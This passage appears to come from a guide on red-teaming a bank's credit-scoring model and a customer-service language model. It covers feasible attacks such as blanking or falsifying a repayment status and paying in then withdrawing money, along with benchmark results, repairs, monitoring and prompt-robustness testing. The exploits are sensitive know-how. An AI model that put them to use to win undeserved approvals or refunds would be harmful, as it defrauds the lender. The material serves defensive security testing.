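The last rule is approximate, but it helps explain what the grid search found. Customer 18421 owed NT$20,018 in August, paid NT$1,326 and owed NT$19,012 in September, so her new charges came to NT$320. If she had paid NT$634,199 and still owed NT$19,012, she would have had to charge or withdraw NT$633,193 in the same month. This is the pay-in-and-withdraw trick at about 30 times the size. It is arithmetically possible, so the bank needs a limit on cost to rule it out.

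Testers should check the rules against real customer records before using them. Customer 18421, for example, went from a status of 0 in August to two months late in September, a jump that seems reasonable to forbid. Either a rule against this jump is wrong or the undocumented code 0 doesn't mean what it seems to. If a rule rejects many genuine records, the search will miss attacks that the bank's system would accept.

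Some tools, such as CaFA, derive rules automatically. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) uses CaFA to attack models of phishing, bank marketing and income. It reports accuracy only on the records that satisfied the derived rules, so readers also need to know how many records did not satisfy them. A derived rule may only describe past customers, in which case an attacker can submit a record that breaks it.

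An input can be valid even if the attacker has no way to produce it. For example, a record showing that a late customer paid on time is valid, but most customers can't edit that field, though an insider can. The list of changeable inputs therefore depends on the attacker in the plan, and it should include the money and effort each change takes. If withdrawing NT$20,000 incurs a 3.5% fee, the trick costs the customer NT$700, and they also have to find the cash for a few days. *Boundary on the Table* suggests weighing an attack's cost against its benefit to the attacker.

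Most published benchmarks instead set the limit on each change in statistical units. Zeng and colleagues let each input change by up to 0.1 standard deviations. On the credit data, that would allow an extra payment of up to NT$1,656 but no change in PAY_0, because one month in PAY_0 is 0.9 standard deviations. A test with that limit would miss both the NT$20,000 trick and the falsified status. Zeng and colleagues describe their limit as a stress test and recommend adding limits based on money.

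### How constraints change the results

A tester can ignore the rules for valid records, discard invalid records after the search, or enforce the rules during it. Zeng and colleagues compared these approaches using one gradient-based attack on neural networks. To enforce the rules, their program repaired each record after every step of the search. For loans from Lending Club, an American lender, it recalculated the monthly instalment from the loan amount, interest rate and term. For example, a $10,000 loan at 1% a month over 36 months has an instalment of $332.14. If the attack reduces the loan to $9,000, the program changes the instalment to $298.93.

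The table shows how many valid records changed the model's prediction, averaged over three runs.

| Data | Discard invalid records afterwards | Repair during the search | Repair, and change only what an attacker could |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lending Club loans | 3.7 | 2,071.0 | 2,832.3 |
| Online payments (IEEE-CIS) | 0.0 | 93.7 | 4.3 |
| Simulated card payments (Sparkov) | 0.0 | 17.0 | 13.0 |

On the loan data, a tester who discarded invalid records would have found about four successful attacks and missed thousands. The first column mostly measures how often the attack fails to produce valid records.

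Restricting the attacker increased the count for loans. With repair alone, 73% of the changed predictions came from valid records, which implies about 2,830 changes in total. The restriction barely altered that total but made every record valid, probably because the search could no longer change fields that it could not repair. For online payments, the restriction removed most of the attacks because the model relied on fields that only the payment company controls. It is therefore important to know how much the credit model's predictions depend on payments, which customers control, and how much on statuses, which the bank records.

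Silva and colleagues found a similar pattern in a CatBoost model that detects network intrusions. HopSkipJump changed 81.8% of its predictions without constraints and 42.9% with them. The unconstrained attack produced invalid records, with values as high as 247,739 in columns that should contain only 0 or 1 to mark a connection's state.

A realistic attacker could do better than 42.9%. The constrained version of HopSkipJump ran as usual and corrected the records only at the end, which undid some of its successes. A2PM, which takes account of valid categories while it runs, changed 89.2% of predictions in 0.17 seconds, compared with 196 seconds for HopSkipJump. It changed numerical inputs by at most 20%. Its rules checked that a connection's protocol and state were valid categories, but not that an intruder could choose them freely, so 89.2% may be too high.

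Their tool, AURORA, also combines results into a robustness score out of 100. The same model scored 65 when averaged over all the constrained attacks and 13 against the strongest one. The average includes ZOO, an attack that never succeeded. Since an attacker can choose the method, a security test should report the lower score.

The strongest evidence on credit scoring comes from Simonetto and colleagues. Their Constrained Adaptive Attack first runs CAPGD, a fast gradient search that repairs records as it goes, then uses evolutionary search on the records where CAPGD failed. They attacked five kinds of neural network trained on Lending Club data, keeping the 19 inputs the lender controls fixed and enforcing ten relationships between inputs. The figures are the percentage of bad loans each model still identified correctly.

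| Model | No attack | Earlier gradient attack | CAPGD | Full attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 69.5 | 69.5 | 27.1 | 7.9 |
| RLN | 68.3 | 68.3 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| VIME | 67.0 | 67.0 | 2.6 | 2.4 |
| STG | 66.4 | 66.4 | 55.5 | 53.6 |
| TabNet | 67.4 | 67.4 | 6.3 | 0.4 |

The earlier attack also followed gradients and penalised broken rules, but it failed every time. A lender who used it would have concluded that all five models were safe, even though an attacker could make four of them miss nearly every bad loan. Much of the improvement came from repairing records at each step. Without these repairs, CAPGD would have left TabNet at 30.4% instead of 6.3%.

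The search budget also mattered. On data about botnets (networks of hijacked computers), RLN caught 94% of malicious traffic after 100 generations of evolutionary search, less than 40% after 200, and none after 1,000. TabTransformer and STG remained robust after 1,000 generations. Testers should increase the budget until the success rate levels off before they describe a model as robust.

*TabularBench* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) extended this work to more than 200 models. Among models with ordinary training, resistance to unconstrained attacks did not predict resistance to constrained ones, so unconstrained tests can't show which model is safer against constrained attacks. The benchmark also shows that some models look robust only because they perform poorly even without an attack. After training on adversarial examples, STG identified only 15.6% of bad loans without an attack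 and 12.1% under attack.

These credit results are for neural networks, and Zeng and colleagues also ran their constrained search only on neural networks. Tree models can also be vulnerable, as *Adversarial Robustness in Financial Machine Learning* (2025) notes and the CatBoost results show. But none of these studies measures how often a feasible attack succeeds on a monotonic gradient-boosted credit model, so the bank has to measure this on its own model.

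### A search the bank can afford

The main test needs few queries because of the monotonic constraints. For each of the 500 refused customers who defaulted, the testers add NT$20,000 to the latest payment and query the model once. If the result is still a refusal, no smaller addition to that payment can change it. If the result is an approval, a boundary search of eight queries finds the smallest payment that produces an approval, to within NT$100.

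The testers should then blank each of the 23 inputs in turn, and all six statuses together. Including the payment test, this takes 25 queries per customer, or 12,500 in total. The remaining 2,500 queries in the sensitivity budget would cover the eight-step search for up to 312 customers. If the broker could repeat the trick every month, they would instead raise all six payments at once, which still takes one query per customer.

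The testers should record approvals that follow an extra payment separately from those that follow a value being left blank. Only the first kind counts towards the plan's limit of five, but the second is worth investigating as a possible weakness in how the model handles missing data.

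## Confirming a suspected vulnerability, repairing it and testing again

Deleting customer 18421's latest repayment status lowered her predicted risk of default from 59.5% to 15.1%. Hall sent that record directly to the model, but in a bank's system it would first pass through forms, databases and checks. Any of these might reject the missing value or fill it in, so testers have to repeat the test on the complete system before they call the result a vulnerability.

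### From lead to confirmed finding

1. Reproduce the result on the deployed system with its input checks switched on.
2. Try variants to find the cause and the limits.
3. Estimate how many cases it affects.
4. Work out what the attack costs and what it gains.
5. Rate the severity.

The testers first send the unaltered record, to check that it still gets 59.5%, and then the altered one. "Blank" can mean an empty field, a field left out of the request, the text "NA" or a code outside the valid range, and the system may treat each differently. The testers also need to see what reaches the model, because some software replaces a missing value with the median. For the latest status (PAY_0), the median is 0. Replacing a blank with 0 would give little protection, because the model treats the two almost equally favourably. The plan allows only ten live requests, so the testers do most of this work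 on the containerised copy with the same checks installed.

Each variant should differ from the original in only one respect. The testers might delete August's status instead of September's, or enter a false status instead of a blank. For customer 18421, a false "paid on time" gives a prediction of 16.3%, nearly as low as the blank does. The underlying weakness is therefore the model's reliance on one field that somebody could alter, so a rule against blanks won't remove it.

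To estimate how many cases are affected, the testers need more than the 11 customers in Hall's ICE curves. With a blank status, ten of those 11 had predicted risks below the bank's 30% cutoff, but most were already below it. The testers should instead use the plan's 500 refused customers who defaulted. If blanking the status gets 310 of them approved, the rate is 62%, with a standard error of about 2 percentage points. The testers should then find out how many statuses could actually be blanked, since an employee might delete a few and a faulty data feed might delete thousands.

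An attack is worth trying if p × g > c, where p is the chance of success, g the gain and c the cost. If the payment trick costs NT$700 in fees and an undeserved increase is worth NT$50,000 to the attacker, the trick is worth trying if it works more than 1.4% of the time. The plan's threshold of 5 in 500, or 1%, is slightly stricter, which is sensible because a broker can pick the accounts most likely to succeed.

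A vulnerability's severity rating should reflect the harm it is likely to cause. A report by the security company AIShield (2024) on a tabular model carries a "critical" alert because an attacker could copy the model with 79% "relative accuracy" using 80,000 queries. If that figure means agreement with the original, a copy that scored the same on the credit data could be worthless, because one that approves everyone would agree with the bank's model on 79% of test customers. The broker in the bank's plan, who sends 20 requests a week, would need about 77 years to send 80,000.

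### A short report template

Oksuz and colleagues recommend that reports on attacks separately name the caller, the person whose data is involved and the attacker, and list any routes that a defence leaves open. The template below includes both. The predicted risks come from Hall's notebook, and the entries marked with an asterisk are invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Finding | Deleting the latest repayment status lowers a late payer's predicted risk as much as the best possible status would |
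| System | Credit-limit model, on a copy with the live input checks; three staff accounts gave the same result live* |
| Attacker | An employee who can edit payment records. A fault in the data feed would have the same effect |
| Caller and data subject | The borrower, in both cases |
| Steps | Score customer 18421 as recorded: 59.5%, refused. Delete PAY_0, change nothing else and score again: 15.1%, approved |
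| Variants | An empty field and an omitted field both work; the form rejects "NA"* |
| Cases affected | 310 of 500 refused customers who later defaulted (62%, 95% interval 58% to 66%)* |
| Cost and loss | A bribe of NT$10,000 for each record; a loss to the bank of NT$50,000 for each approval* |
| Severity | High. A feed fault affecting 100 such customers would cost about NT$3.1 million*. Outside the plan's failure criterion, which counts only extra payments |
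| Cause | The training data had no blanks, and the trees treat a blank like a status of −2 |
| Repair | Send blanks to a person; check the status against the payment ledger |
| Retest | Blank and false statuses, other blank fields, and a new search by someone who knows the repair |
| Still open | An employee who can alter the ledger itself |

### How the tools check each other

The residuals first pointed to PAY_0, because the model missed most of the defaulters whose latest status was good. Sensitivity analysis then showed that predicted risk jumps between one and two months late, and that the model treats a blank as a good status. In the search around customer 18421, deleting only her PAY_0 value got her approved.

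An outsider might be able to discover this. In a later notebook, Hall attacked a similar monotonic model without using its training data. Hall guessed plausible distributions for ten inputs, simulated 10,000 customers and calculated partial dependence from the model's predictions. Hall then searched more than 130,000 altered versions of one simulated customer and found predicted risks from 12.7% to 65.0%. The lowest were for versions with credit limits above NT$2.5 million, more than twice the highest limit in the real data.

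Hall also trained a decision tree on the model's predictions for the 10,000 invented customers. The tree resembled a surrogate from an earlier lesson and gave a rough picture of how the model worked, though Hall doesn't report its fidelity. An outsider can learn a good deal from guessed data with enough queries. The partial dependence curves alone took about 2 million predictions, using about 20 values of each of ten inputs for each customer. The bank's broker, with 240 requests, couldn't repeat this.

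The blank status is different, because an outsider could find it with two requests, one complete and one with the field missing, if the form allows blanks. A surrogate trained only on complete records wouldn't reveal it, however high its fidelity, because the surrogate's treatment of blanks would depend on its own software.

The tools will sometimes give conflicting results, and the conflict can itself be informative.

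| Conflict | Likely explanation | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| Large residuals in a group, but changing the input has little effect | The model lacks information or underuses the input | Compare the group's default rate with its average predicted risk |
| Small residuals, but changing the input has a large effect | The model suits past customers, and none of them tried the trick | Find out who can change the input, then test feasible changes |
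| An attack works on the surrogate but not on the deployed system | The surrogate is wrong there, or an input check stopped the attack | Send the record to the model behind the checks |
| ICE shows a large drop, but the search finds nothing | The search skipped that value or its rules excluded it | Send the exact record from the ICE curve |

To settle such conflicts, testers should run the exact record through the deployed system to see whether a change works, rather than take a majority vote. They should use the true outcomes and the facts behind the record to judge whether the approval was deserved. If an attack gets past the model but the input checks stop it, they should record a weakness that is blocked only while those checks stay in place.

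### Repairing the blank status

The simplest repair is a rule that sends any request with a blank status to a person. None of the 30,000 customers had a missing value, so the rule would not have delayed any of them. But an employee could bypass the rule by entering "paid on time" instead, so the bank also needs to calculate the status from its payment ledger when each request arrives and log every edit to that ledger.

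Hall and Burt recommend model assertions, which are business rules that correct or override predictions. The bank could refer anyone the ledger shows is at least two months late, whatever the model predicts. At the 25% cutoff in Hall's residual notebook, the model already flags all of these customers, so the rule wouldn't change any decisions on records that haven't been falsified.

Lowering the approval cutoff would be a much more disruptive repair. To refuse customer 18421 with a blank status, the bank would have to lower the cutoff to about 15%. On the test data, this would raise total refusals from 1,937 to 4,795, and refusals of customers who in fact repaid from 860 to 3,179.

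Hall suggests several repairs for the model's reliance on PAY_0, including blanking some values during training. If the bank blanked a random 10% of statuses, the model would learn that customers with blanks default about as often as everyone else, after allowing for their other inputs, and would stop treating a blank as the best status. But the overall default rate is 22%, below the cutoff, so deleting a bad status could still get many late payers approved.

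Hall also suggests a rule that replaces values with blanks during scoring when a customer's inputs form an unrealistic combination. In this model, the rule could make matters worse, because blanking the status of a customer who was two months late would have the same effect as the attack. The bank would have to repair its treatment of blanks before adopting the rule.

The payment trick needs a separate repair, because the payments are genuine. If the bank ignored payments that a customer withdrew within seven days, a broker could wait eight days. Using the average balance over the month would be harder to evade, because the money would have to stay in the account.

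### Making the model harder to attack

Monotonic constraints didn't prevent either weakness, since they control the direction of an effect but not its size. Regularisation limits size. In XGBoost, L2 regularisation adds a penalty, λ, that shrinks the value of each leaf:

leaf value = −G / (H + λ)

G is the sum of p − y over the leaf's customers, and H is the sum of p(1 − p). In the first tree, every p is about 0.22. Raising λ from 1 to 10 cuts the value of a leaf with 20 customers from 77% of its unpenalised size to 26%. For a leaf with 2,000 customers, the value falls only from 99.7% to 97%. Regularisation therefore weakens rules learned from a few unusual or falsified records, but has little effect on a jump learned from thousands of customers, such as the one between one and two months late.

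The *Red-Teaming XGBoost* chapter of O'Reilly's *Machine Learning for High-Risk Applications* compares an ordinary XGBoost model with one that has both constraints and strong L2 regularisation, to see whether transparency and regularisation are adequate defences. Because the second model adds both defences at once, the comparison can't separate their effects on attack success. The bank could separate them by training four models (one with neither defence, one with only constraints, one with only regularisation and one with both) and attacking them all with the same query budget.

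Some simpler models allow a guarantee. *Provably Robust Boosted Decision Stumps and Trees against Adversarial Attacks* (Andriushchenko and Hein, 2019) studies boosted stumps, which are trees with a single split. Each stump uses one input, so the worst possible change can be found for each input separately and the results added up. If each input can move by no more than a fixed amount, finding the exact worst case for T stumps takes a number of steps proportional to T log T. The bank's monotonic constraints allow a single-query test that gives a similar guarantee, but only for the stated ranges and not for blanks.

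Adversarial training adds attacked records, with their correct outcomes, to the training data. Niewzwaag and colleagues tried this on Lending Club loans with logistic regression, an ordinary neural network and a transformer, using four kinds of attack. Training on a mixture of attacks gave the most balanced protection and preserved performance on unaltered records. Some evidence for boosted trees comes from a comparison of models on images of handwritten digits. The boosted trees were less robust than the other models, but repeated retraining on adversarial examples made them three times harder to evade and slightly more accurate.

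These results may not hold for the credit model, where a few inputs matter far more than any single pixel does in an image. Adversarial training can also reduce accuracy, as it did for the STG network on the loan data. The attacked records must be feasible too, because Simonetto and colleagues found that developers who ignore the rules for valid records can choose a worse defence. If an altered record is identical to an honest customer's, more training can't help, because the model has to give both the same prediction and only outside information can separate them.

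### Limiting what outsiders can learn

Other defences reduce the information that each reply contains. The table gives some measured effects from the review by Oksuz and colleagues.

| Defence | Measured effect | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Slightly alter explanations of images | The copying attack's accuracy changed by 0.49 to 0.65 percentage points | Almost everything |
| Clip, mask or add noise to explanations of images | Leakage about who was in the training data fell by 46.5% to 95%, and the explanations lost at most 3.3% of their usefulness on average | Copying, which the experiment didn't test |
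| Add noise to probabilities but not explanations (MemGuard) | Membership attacks that used explanations still had an AUC of 0.872 to 0.885 | The explanations |

Withholding scores makes a model harder to copy but doesn't prevent copying. When Tramèr and colleagues hid the probabilities, copying a linear model took about 20 times as many queries but still worked. Dreadnode's tool includes an attack for services that return only a class, although full probabilities give the highest fidelity, according to its documentation. Withholding explanations may help even less, since CUTPURSE did better on average without them. If a bank adds noise to its explanations, an attacker can remove some of it by averaging repeated answers, so the bank should return the same answer each time it receives the same request.

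Differentially private training adds noise while the model learns, which limits how much any one record can affect the trained model. It is the strongest general protection for the people in the training data, but it doesn't stop someone from copying the model or protect the details of a new applicant. Oksuz and colleagues report that practical settings reduced membership inference but could substantially damage both predictions and explanations.

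Rate limits make copying a model slower. Tramèr and colleagues needed 631 seconds to make the 1,150 queries that recovered their German credit tree. At the broker's limit of 20 requests a week, the same attack would take more than a year. But an attacker with 1,000 accounts could finish in two weeks, and some attacks that use counterfactuals need so few queries that they look like ordinary use. Rate limits also don't stop an exploit that works on the first request, such as submitting a blank status.

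### Retesting with new attacks

A repaired model may resist the saved examples and still be just as vulnerable. Suppose one refused customer could get approved by paying NT$10,500, and retraining raises that threshold to NT$10,900. A tester who only replayed the saved example would see it fail and report that the repair worked, even though an attacker could still get approved by paying another NT$400.

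Some published defences have failed in a similar way, making gradients useless to an attacker without removing the weaknesses the gradients had revealed. *Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples* describes an attack called BPDA that got past many of these defences by replacing the part of the model that blocks gradients with a smooth approximation. Gradient attacks fail on the credit model even before any repair, so their failure after a repair wouldn't show that the repair had worked.

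The retest should begin with the original exploit, because a repair that doesn't stop it has failed. The testers then search again from the start, on customers whom the developers didn't use for the repair, and are allowed at least as many queries as in the original search. Someone who knows exactly how the repair works should design some of the attacks. If the bank now rejects blanks, for instance, that person would try false statuses, old copies of the record, and requests sent while the ledger is unavailable.

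The testers should also use a different kind of search. Simonetto and colleagues describe two earlier attacks designed to follow the rules for valid records. The gradient-based attack, CPGD, often failed to change the prediction and satisfy the rules at the same time, while the evolutionary attack, MOEVA, succeeded far more often. For tree models, some attacks move between neighbouring combinations of leaves, which avoids the problem of flat gradients.

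The retest also has to measure how the repair affects honest customers. If approvals of blank records fell from 310 in 500 to 0, but the new checks sent 8% of ordinary requests to staff, the bank might prefer a narrower rule. The testers should repeat the residual analysis too, since retraining can create new error slices.

### Watching for attacks after the repair

A benchmark model can score each live request alongside the deployed model. Hall's later notebook shows what this might catch. Hall took the records of eight customers who were two months late and had defaulted, changed their latest status to 1.5, set one earlier payment to NT$2,323 and relabelled them as having repaid. A model trained on the altered data gave these records risks of 13% to 25%, while one trained on clean data gave them 55% to 60%. The smallest gap was 35 percentage points, so a rule that referred any request with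 a gap above 20 points would have caught all eight.

The example makes the method look better than it is, because Hall scored the altered records themselves, and most were probably in the training data. A rule that statuses must be whole numbers would have rejected them anyway. A benchmark also doesn't help when a false input causes both models to make the same mistake. If both use the same deleted status, they may both approve the request, so the benchmark should use a separate source where possible. Hall's article for O'Reilly adds that the bank must protect the benchmark and its data from tampering.

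A leaf that receives unusually many requests is another warning sign. If a leaf held 0.1% of the training data and the bank receives 2,000 requests a week, about two should reach it. The probability of twelve or more would be about one in 700,000 if requests were independent and customers hadn't changed. But in a recession many honest customers would start reaching the leaves for late payers, so an unusual count is a reason to read the records rather than refuse the requests.

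Near-duplicate requests may come from an attacker who is imitating a favoured customer or searching for the decision boundary, since the last few records in a boundary search are almost identical. The bank should look for them by comparing requests across accounts, after rescaling the inputs so that large money amounts don't dominate the comparison. Hall proposes recording the number of similar queries as an input, and perhaps training later models to treat a high number as a bad sign. Human review is safer, because a model trained this way could penalise honest customers with similar records, such as people who rarely use their cards. An attacker could also harm a particular customer by submitting many copies of that customer's details.

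PRADA is designed to detect model extraction. It measures how far each of a client's queries lies from that client's earlier ones, and raises an alarm if the distances stop following a roughly normal distribution. Oksuz and colleagues rate the evidence that it works against explanation-based attacks as partial or indirect. PRADA is weakest when an attacker needs few queries or spreads them over many identities. The bank's broker does both, sending only 12 requests from each account, so the bank would have to pool accounts that share a device, an address or a broker to give the test enough queries.

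For forensic work, the bank needs to log each request as it arrived, the values that reached the model, the model version, the prediction, and who last edited each field. After confirming the blank-status finding, it should search the old logs for approvals with a missing status and recalculate each one from the ledger. A cluster of such approvals with records edited by one employee would point to an attack, while a cluster on a single night across unrelated accounts would suggest a fault in the data feed.

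## Applying the three tools to language models

Suppose the bank also uses a language model to handle customers' messages. The model answers simple questions, can refund small fees, and passes reports of fraud to a person. SR 26-2 excludes generative AI, so the bank has to work out for itself how to test this model.

A credit record has 23 inputs, but a message has no fixed list of inputs for a tester to vary. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10,000²⁰ = 10⁸⁰ strings of 20 words. There is no single residual either, because many replies to the same question can be right. The same message can also get different replies on different runs. *Same Feedback, Different Answer* (2026) cites research in which this happened even with settings meant to make the replies identical.

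Testers can partly replace the missing list of inputs with a list of each text's features. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) uses ADeLe, a collection of 16,108 test questions, each with 18 scores for the knowledge and skills it demands. The bank could more simply record each message's language, its length and whether the customer mentions a sum of money. Two messages with the same recorded features can still get different replies, so a pattern in these features only suggests where to look.

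### Grades instead of residuals

If the model only chooses between "refer" and "don't refer" and returns a probability, the log-loss still works. For written replies, a grade replaces the residual. A person, a program or another language model compares each reply with a correct answer or a set of rules and marks it right or wrong.

Graders also make mistakes, and these can create false error slices. If e is the model's true error rate in a group, s is the share of real errors that the grader catches, and f is the share of good replies it wrongly rejects, the measured error rate is

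e × s + (1 − e) × f

Suppose the model gets 5% of replies wrong in every language, and the grader catches all of these errors. If the grader also rejects 1% of good replies in English and 10% in Spanish, the measured error rates are about 6% and 14.5%. A slice search would flag Spanish, although the model is equally accurate in both languages.

*MARO* (2026) lists known biases of language models as graders, including a preference for longer answers and for their own answers, and notes that verdicts can vary between identical calls. Grading each reply several times averages out the random variation but not the biases. To find the biases, people should grade a random sample of replies from inside and outside the suspected slice, including some that the automated grader passed.

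### Finding the members of a slice

Asked whether London or Montreal is further north, GPT-5 answered Montreal. It also said that someone moving from Ulaanbaatar to Paris would go south. Both answers are wrong, perhaps because the model associates cold places with the north. Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025), in *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*, use this example to show how separate errors can belong to one slice. Their method reduces the number of examples that a person has to read:

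1. A person marks a few examples as inside or outside the slice.
2. A small classifier learns to tell them apart, using a language model's internal representation of each text.
3. The program picks the examples that the classifier is least sure about.
4. The person marks those, and the cycle repeats.

The test used a toxicity-classification dataset of online comments, with representations from Llama 3.1 8B. Picking uncertain examples worked better than picking at random or aiming for variety. The test included three measures of uncertainty, but when the only answers are "inside" and "outside", all three give the highest score to the comment whose probability is closest to 50%.

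Overall, the method reached competitive accuracy with 2% to 10% of the slice labels. For the "disagree" slice, which is based on readers' reactions, a neural network reached 85.8% accuracy with 250 of 12,504 labels, but it needed careful tuning. A simpler classifier reached 83.0% with 1,000 labels. Slices based on identity, such as "female" or "Christian", needed only a few hundred labels even with the simpler classifier, probably because comments in these slices share obvious words.

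These figures measure how well the classifier recognised members of slices that people had already defined. They don't measure whether a toxicity model makes more mistakes on those comments, or whether the method would find a slice nobody had thought of. As with the default data, accuracy can be high simply because most cases belong to one class. The method is most useful to a tester who has a handful of similar errors and wants to find the rest.

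### Choosing what to retest after a change

A new model or new instructions can raise the average score but still make some slices worse. *CASPER* (Muse, Briand and colleagues, 2026) studied coding agents, in which a language model uses software tools to fix programs. Replacing Claude 4.5 Sonnet with Claude 4.5 Opus raised the share of 500 tasks solved from 71.4% to 76.8%, but the failure rate rose in 7 of 52 slices. New instructions for another model raised its score from 37.8% to 62.4%, but 12 of 60 slices got worse.

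CASPER looks for these slices without repeating every task. It calculates ten signals from the old version's logs, such as the share of steps spent on testing. An evolutionary search then groups tasks with similar signals and mostly the same outcome. After the change, testers rerun one to four tasks from each slice, and CASPER ranks the slices by how likely they are to have worsened. With 52 slices, this takes 52 to 208 runs instead of 500. The best versions of CASPER beat a random order by 8% to 49% on a measure of how early the worsened slices appear in the ranking.

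Some slices may appear to get worse only by chance. Muse and colleagues count a slice as worse if its failure rate rises at all, and a slice can contain as few as five tasks. Suppose the old version solved all five tasks in a slice, and its chance of solving each one is 95%. If testers ran the same version again, the probability of at least one failure would be 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23%. Testers should therefore run the old version twice and count the slices that appear to get worse between runs.

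So far, the evidence covers only coding, where automatic tests grade the results. One of the signals also requires knowing the correct fix, so the bank would have to design its own signals for customer messages.

### Changing the wording

For sensitivity analysis, testers can rewrite a prompt without changing its meaning by substituting synonyms, reordering the sentence, or changing the spacing and punctuation. *Same Meaning, Different Scores* (2026) automates the first two methods, using controlled synonyms and rules based on sentence structure. For example, a tester might change "Someone took money from my account yesterday" to "Yesterday someone took money from my account", and the bank's model should refer both messages to a person.

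Older models could be very sensitive to such changes. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier test of Llama 2 70B, a model from 2023, in which the scores for the best and worst prompts differed by 45 percentage points.

Rigid grading can exaggerate a model's sensitivity to the prompt. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested models on multiple-choice science questions in 12 prompt templates. Gemma 2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points, when a program compared the probabilities the model assigned to the listed options. The standard deviation was half a point when another language model graded Gemma 2's written answers.

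Individual answers still changed. People graded Gemma 2's answers to 50 of the questions, and at least one template changed the verdict for 14% of those questions. The share was 48% on a harder science test. The average can therefore hide the changes that matter to an attacker, as partial dependence does for the credit model.

*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect on open models and two leading models from 2025. The table shows how many percentage points accuracy fell under the most harmful change of each type, averaged over six multiple-choice tests.

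| Change to the prompt | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5, minimal reasoning | Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typos, split words or extra spaces | 6.5 | 9.3 | 7.5 | 9.4 |
| Quotation marks, spaces or new lines around the prompt | 1.9 | 0.8 | 6.7 | 21.6 |
| Added persona, emotional phrase or explanation | 1.6 | 4.8 | 1.9 | 14.8 |
| Paraphrase | 0.4 | 5.7 | 0.9 | 0.0 |

The leading models handled stray punctuation much better than the smallest Llama did, but they were not much better with typos. Asking Claude to reason step by step made it more accurate overall but reduced the average loss caused by the worst word-level changes only from 2.8 to 2.4 points. The bank should therefore include misspelt messages in its tests, especially since real customers will send them.

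Counting a question as correct only if the model answers every version correctly gives much larger drops. *The Wording Effect* (Thakur, An and colleagues, 2026) tested eight smaller open models with an average of about 20 rewordings per problem. Phi-4 solved 93.4% of school maths problems as originally worded, but only 38.2% under every wording. A 55-point drop like this can occur even if a typical rewording barely changes accuracy. A model with an independent 95% chance of answering each version correctly would get all 21 versions of a problem right only 34% of the time.

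Strict scoring also magnifies mistakes in the test. If 2% of the rewordings that pass the checks have a changed correct answer, about a third of problems with 20 rewordings will contain at least one bad question. In one example, a rewording split a problem about the thickness of books into several smaller questions. The printed part omits the measurements, and Phi-4 replied that it didn't have enough information. Thakur and colleagues used language models to write, check and grade the rewordings. When they used different models for all three jobs, the average share of problems lost through rewording fell from 46% to 34%. They didn't compare any of the models with human graders.

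Rewording a prompt without changing its meaning is even harder in open-ended tasks. *AlienBench* (2026) prompts models to imagine an alien organism and scores the organism's novelty. Mistral Large 4's average score ranged from 5.16 to 7.97 across six wordings of the prompt. One wording said that the organism had "evolved" on its planet, which arguably changes the task.

### Separating a real effect from run-to-run variation

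If a model has a 50% chance of answering a question correctly regardless of wording, testing two wordings once each will give different results half the time. Romanou and colleagues ran each wording once. They attribute about half of the variation in results to wording for most open models, and more than a quarter for the two commercial models, but note that these are upper limits because they include run-to-run variation.

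Repeated runs allow testers to separate the sources. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) divides the variance of a score into differences between questions and differences between runs. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) also separates out the wording. In simplified form,

V = V_question + V_wording + V_run

If pᵢⱼ is the probability of a correct answer to question i under wording j, V_run is the average of pᵢⱼ(1 − pᵢⱼ). V_wording is the variance of pᵢⱼ across the wordings of each question, averaged over the questions. In the example above, V_wording is 0 and V_run is 0.25.

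To test one rewording, the bank's testers can run both versions of each message several times and subtract one success rate from the other. This cancels out differences in difficulty between messages. Suppose the average drop over 200 messages is 4 percentage points, and the differences have a standard deviation of 25 points. The standard error is 25/√200, or 1.8 points, so the 95% interval runs from 0.5 to 7.5 points and the effect is probably real. If the testers try many rewordings, they need to correct for multiple tests, as in a slice search.

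For estimating an average score, adding messages usually helps more than repeating them. With N messages and R runs of each, the variance of the average is

V_question/N + V_run/(NR)

If V_question is 0.15 and V_run is 0.05, running 100 messages once each gives a standard error of 4.5 percentage points. With 500 queries, running each message five times lowers the error only to 4.0 points, while running 500 different messages once each lowers it to 2.0.

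Treating five runs of 100 messages as 500 independent results would also give 2.0, half the true figure. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) measured this error for 16 models on 99 programming problems. The intervals for predicted performance on new problems were typically about half as wide as they should have been.

Repeated runs matter more when testing a specific exploit. Suppose a false claim gets the bank's model to refund a fee 2% of the time. A tester who tries it once will probably see a refusal, but a customer who can send it 50 times has a 64% chance of at least one refund.

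To find such cases with fewer queries, the testers can start by running several rewordings of each message once. Thakur and colleagues found that one rewording revealed only 30% of the problems whose verdict changed under the full set, while five revealed 74% and ten revealed 93%. For 200 messages, running the originals and ten rewordings of each takes 2,200 queries. If the result appears to change for 60 messages, running the original and the suspect wording 20 more times each takes another 2,400. As with error slices, the testers should use only the new runs to estimate the effect.

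### Copies and failure predictors

Testers can train a surrogate on the deployed model's replies and try attacks on the surrogate. They need a grader to measure how closely its replies match the deployed model's, because two replies can mean the same thing in different words. Attacks developed on open models sometimes work on closed ones too, but as with the credit model, testers should count only attacks that succeed on the deployed system.

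A failure predictor is usually a smaller model that estimates how likely a larger one is to fail. It could choose the 200 messages most worth grading out of 10,000, but it can't show what the wrong replies would contain.

Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, predict whether a coding agent will solve a task from

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ_m + θ_s − β))

Here θ_m is the language model's ability, θ_s is the contribution of the software around it, and β is the task's difficulty, estimated from its description, code and tests. If θ_m + θ_s = 1, the chance of success is 73% for a task of difficulty 0 and 27% for one of difficulty 2. The formula can't predict results for a language model that is missing from the training data.

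Other researchers have tested how well predictors transfer. *FailureScope* (2026) leaves out one model at a time and predicts its failures from those of similar models. *Generalized Correctness Models* (Xiao, Patil and colleagues, 2025) trains a small language model on the past successes and failures of eight models, including its own. *Beyond Scores* (2026) estimates 41 models' abilities on one test and predicts their answers on another.

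| Study | What was new to the predictor | AUC |
|---|---|---|
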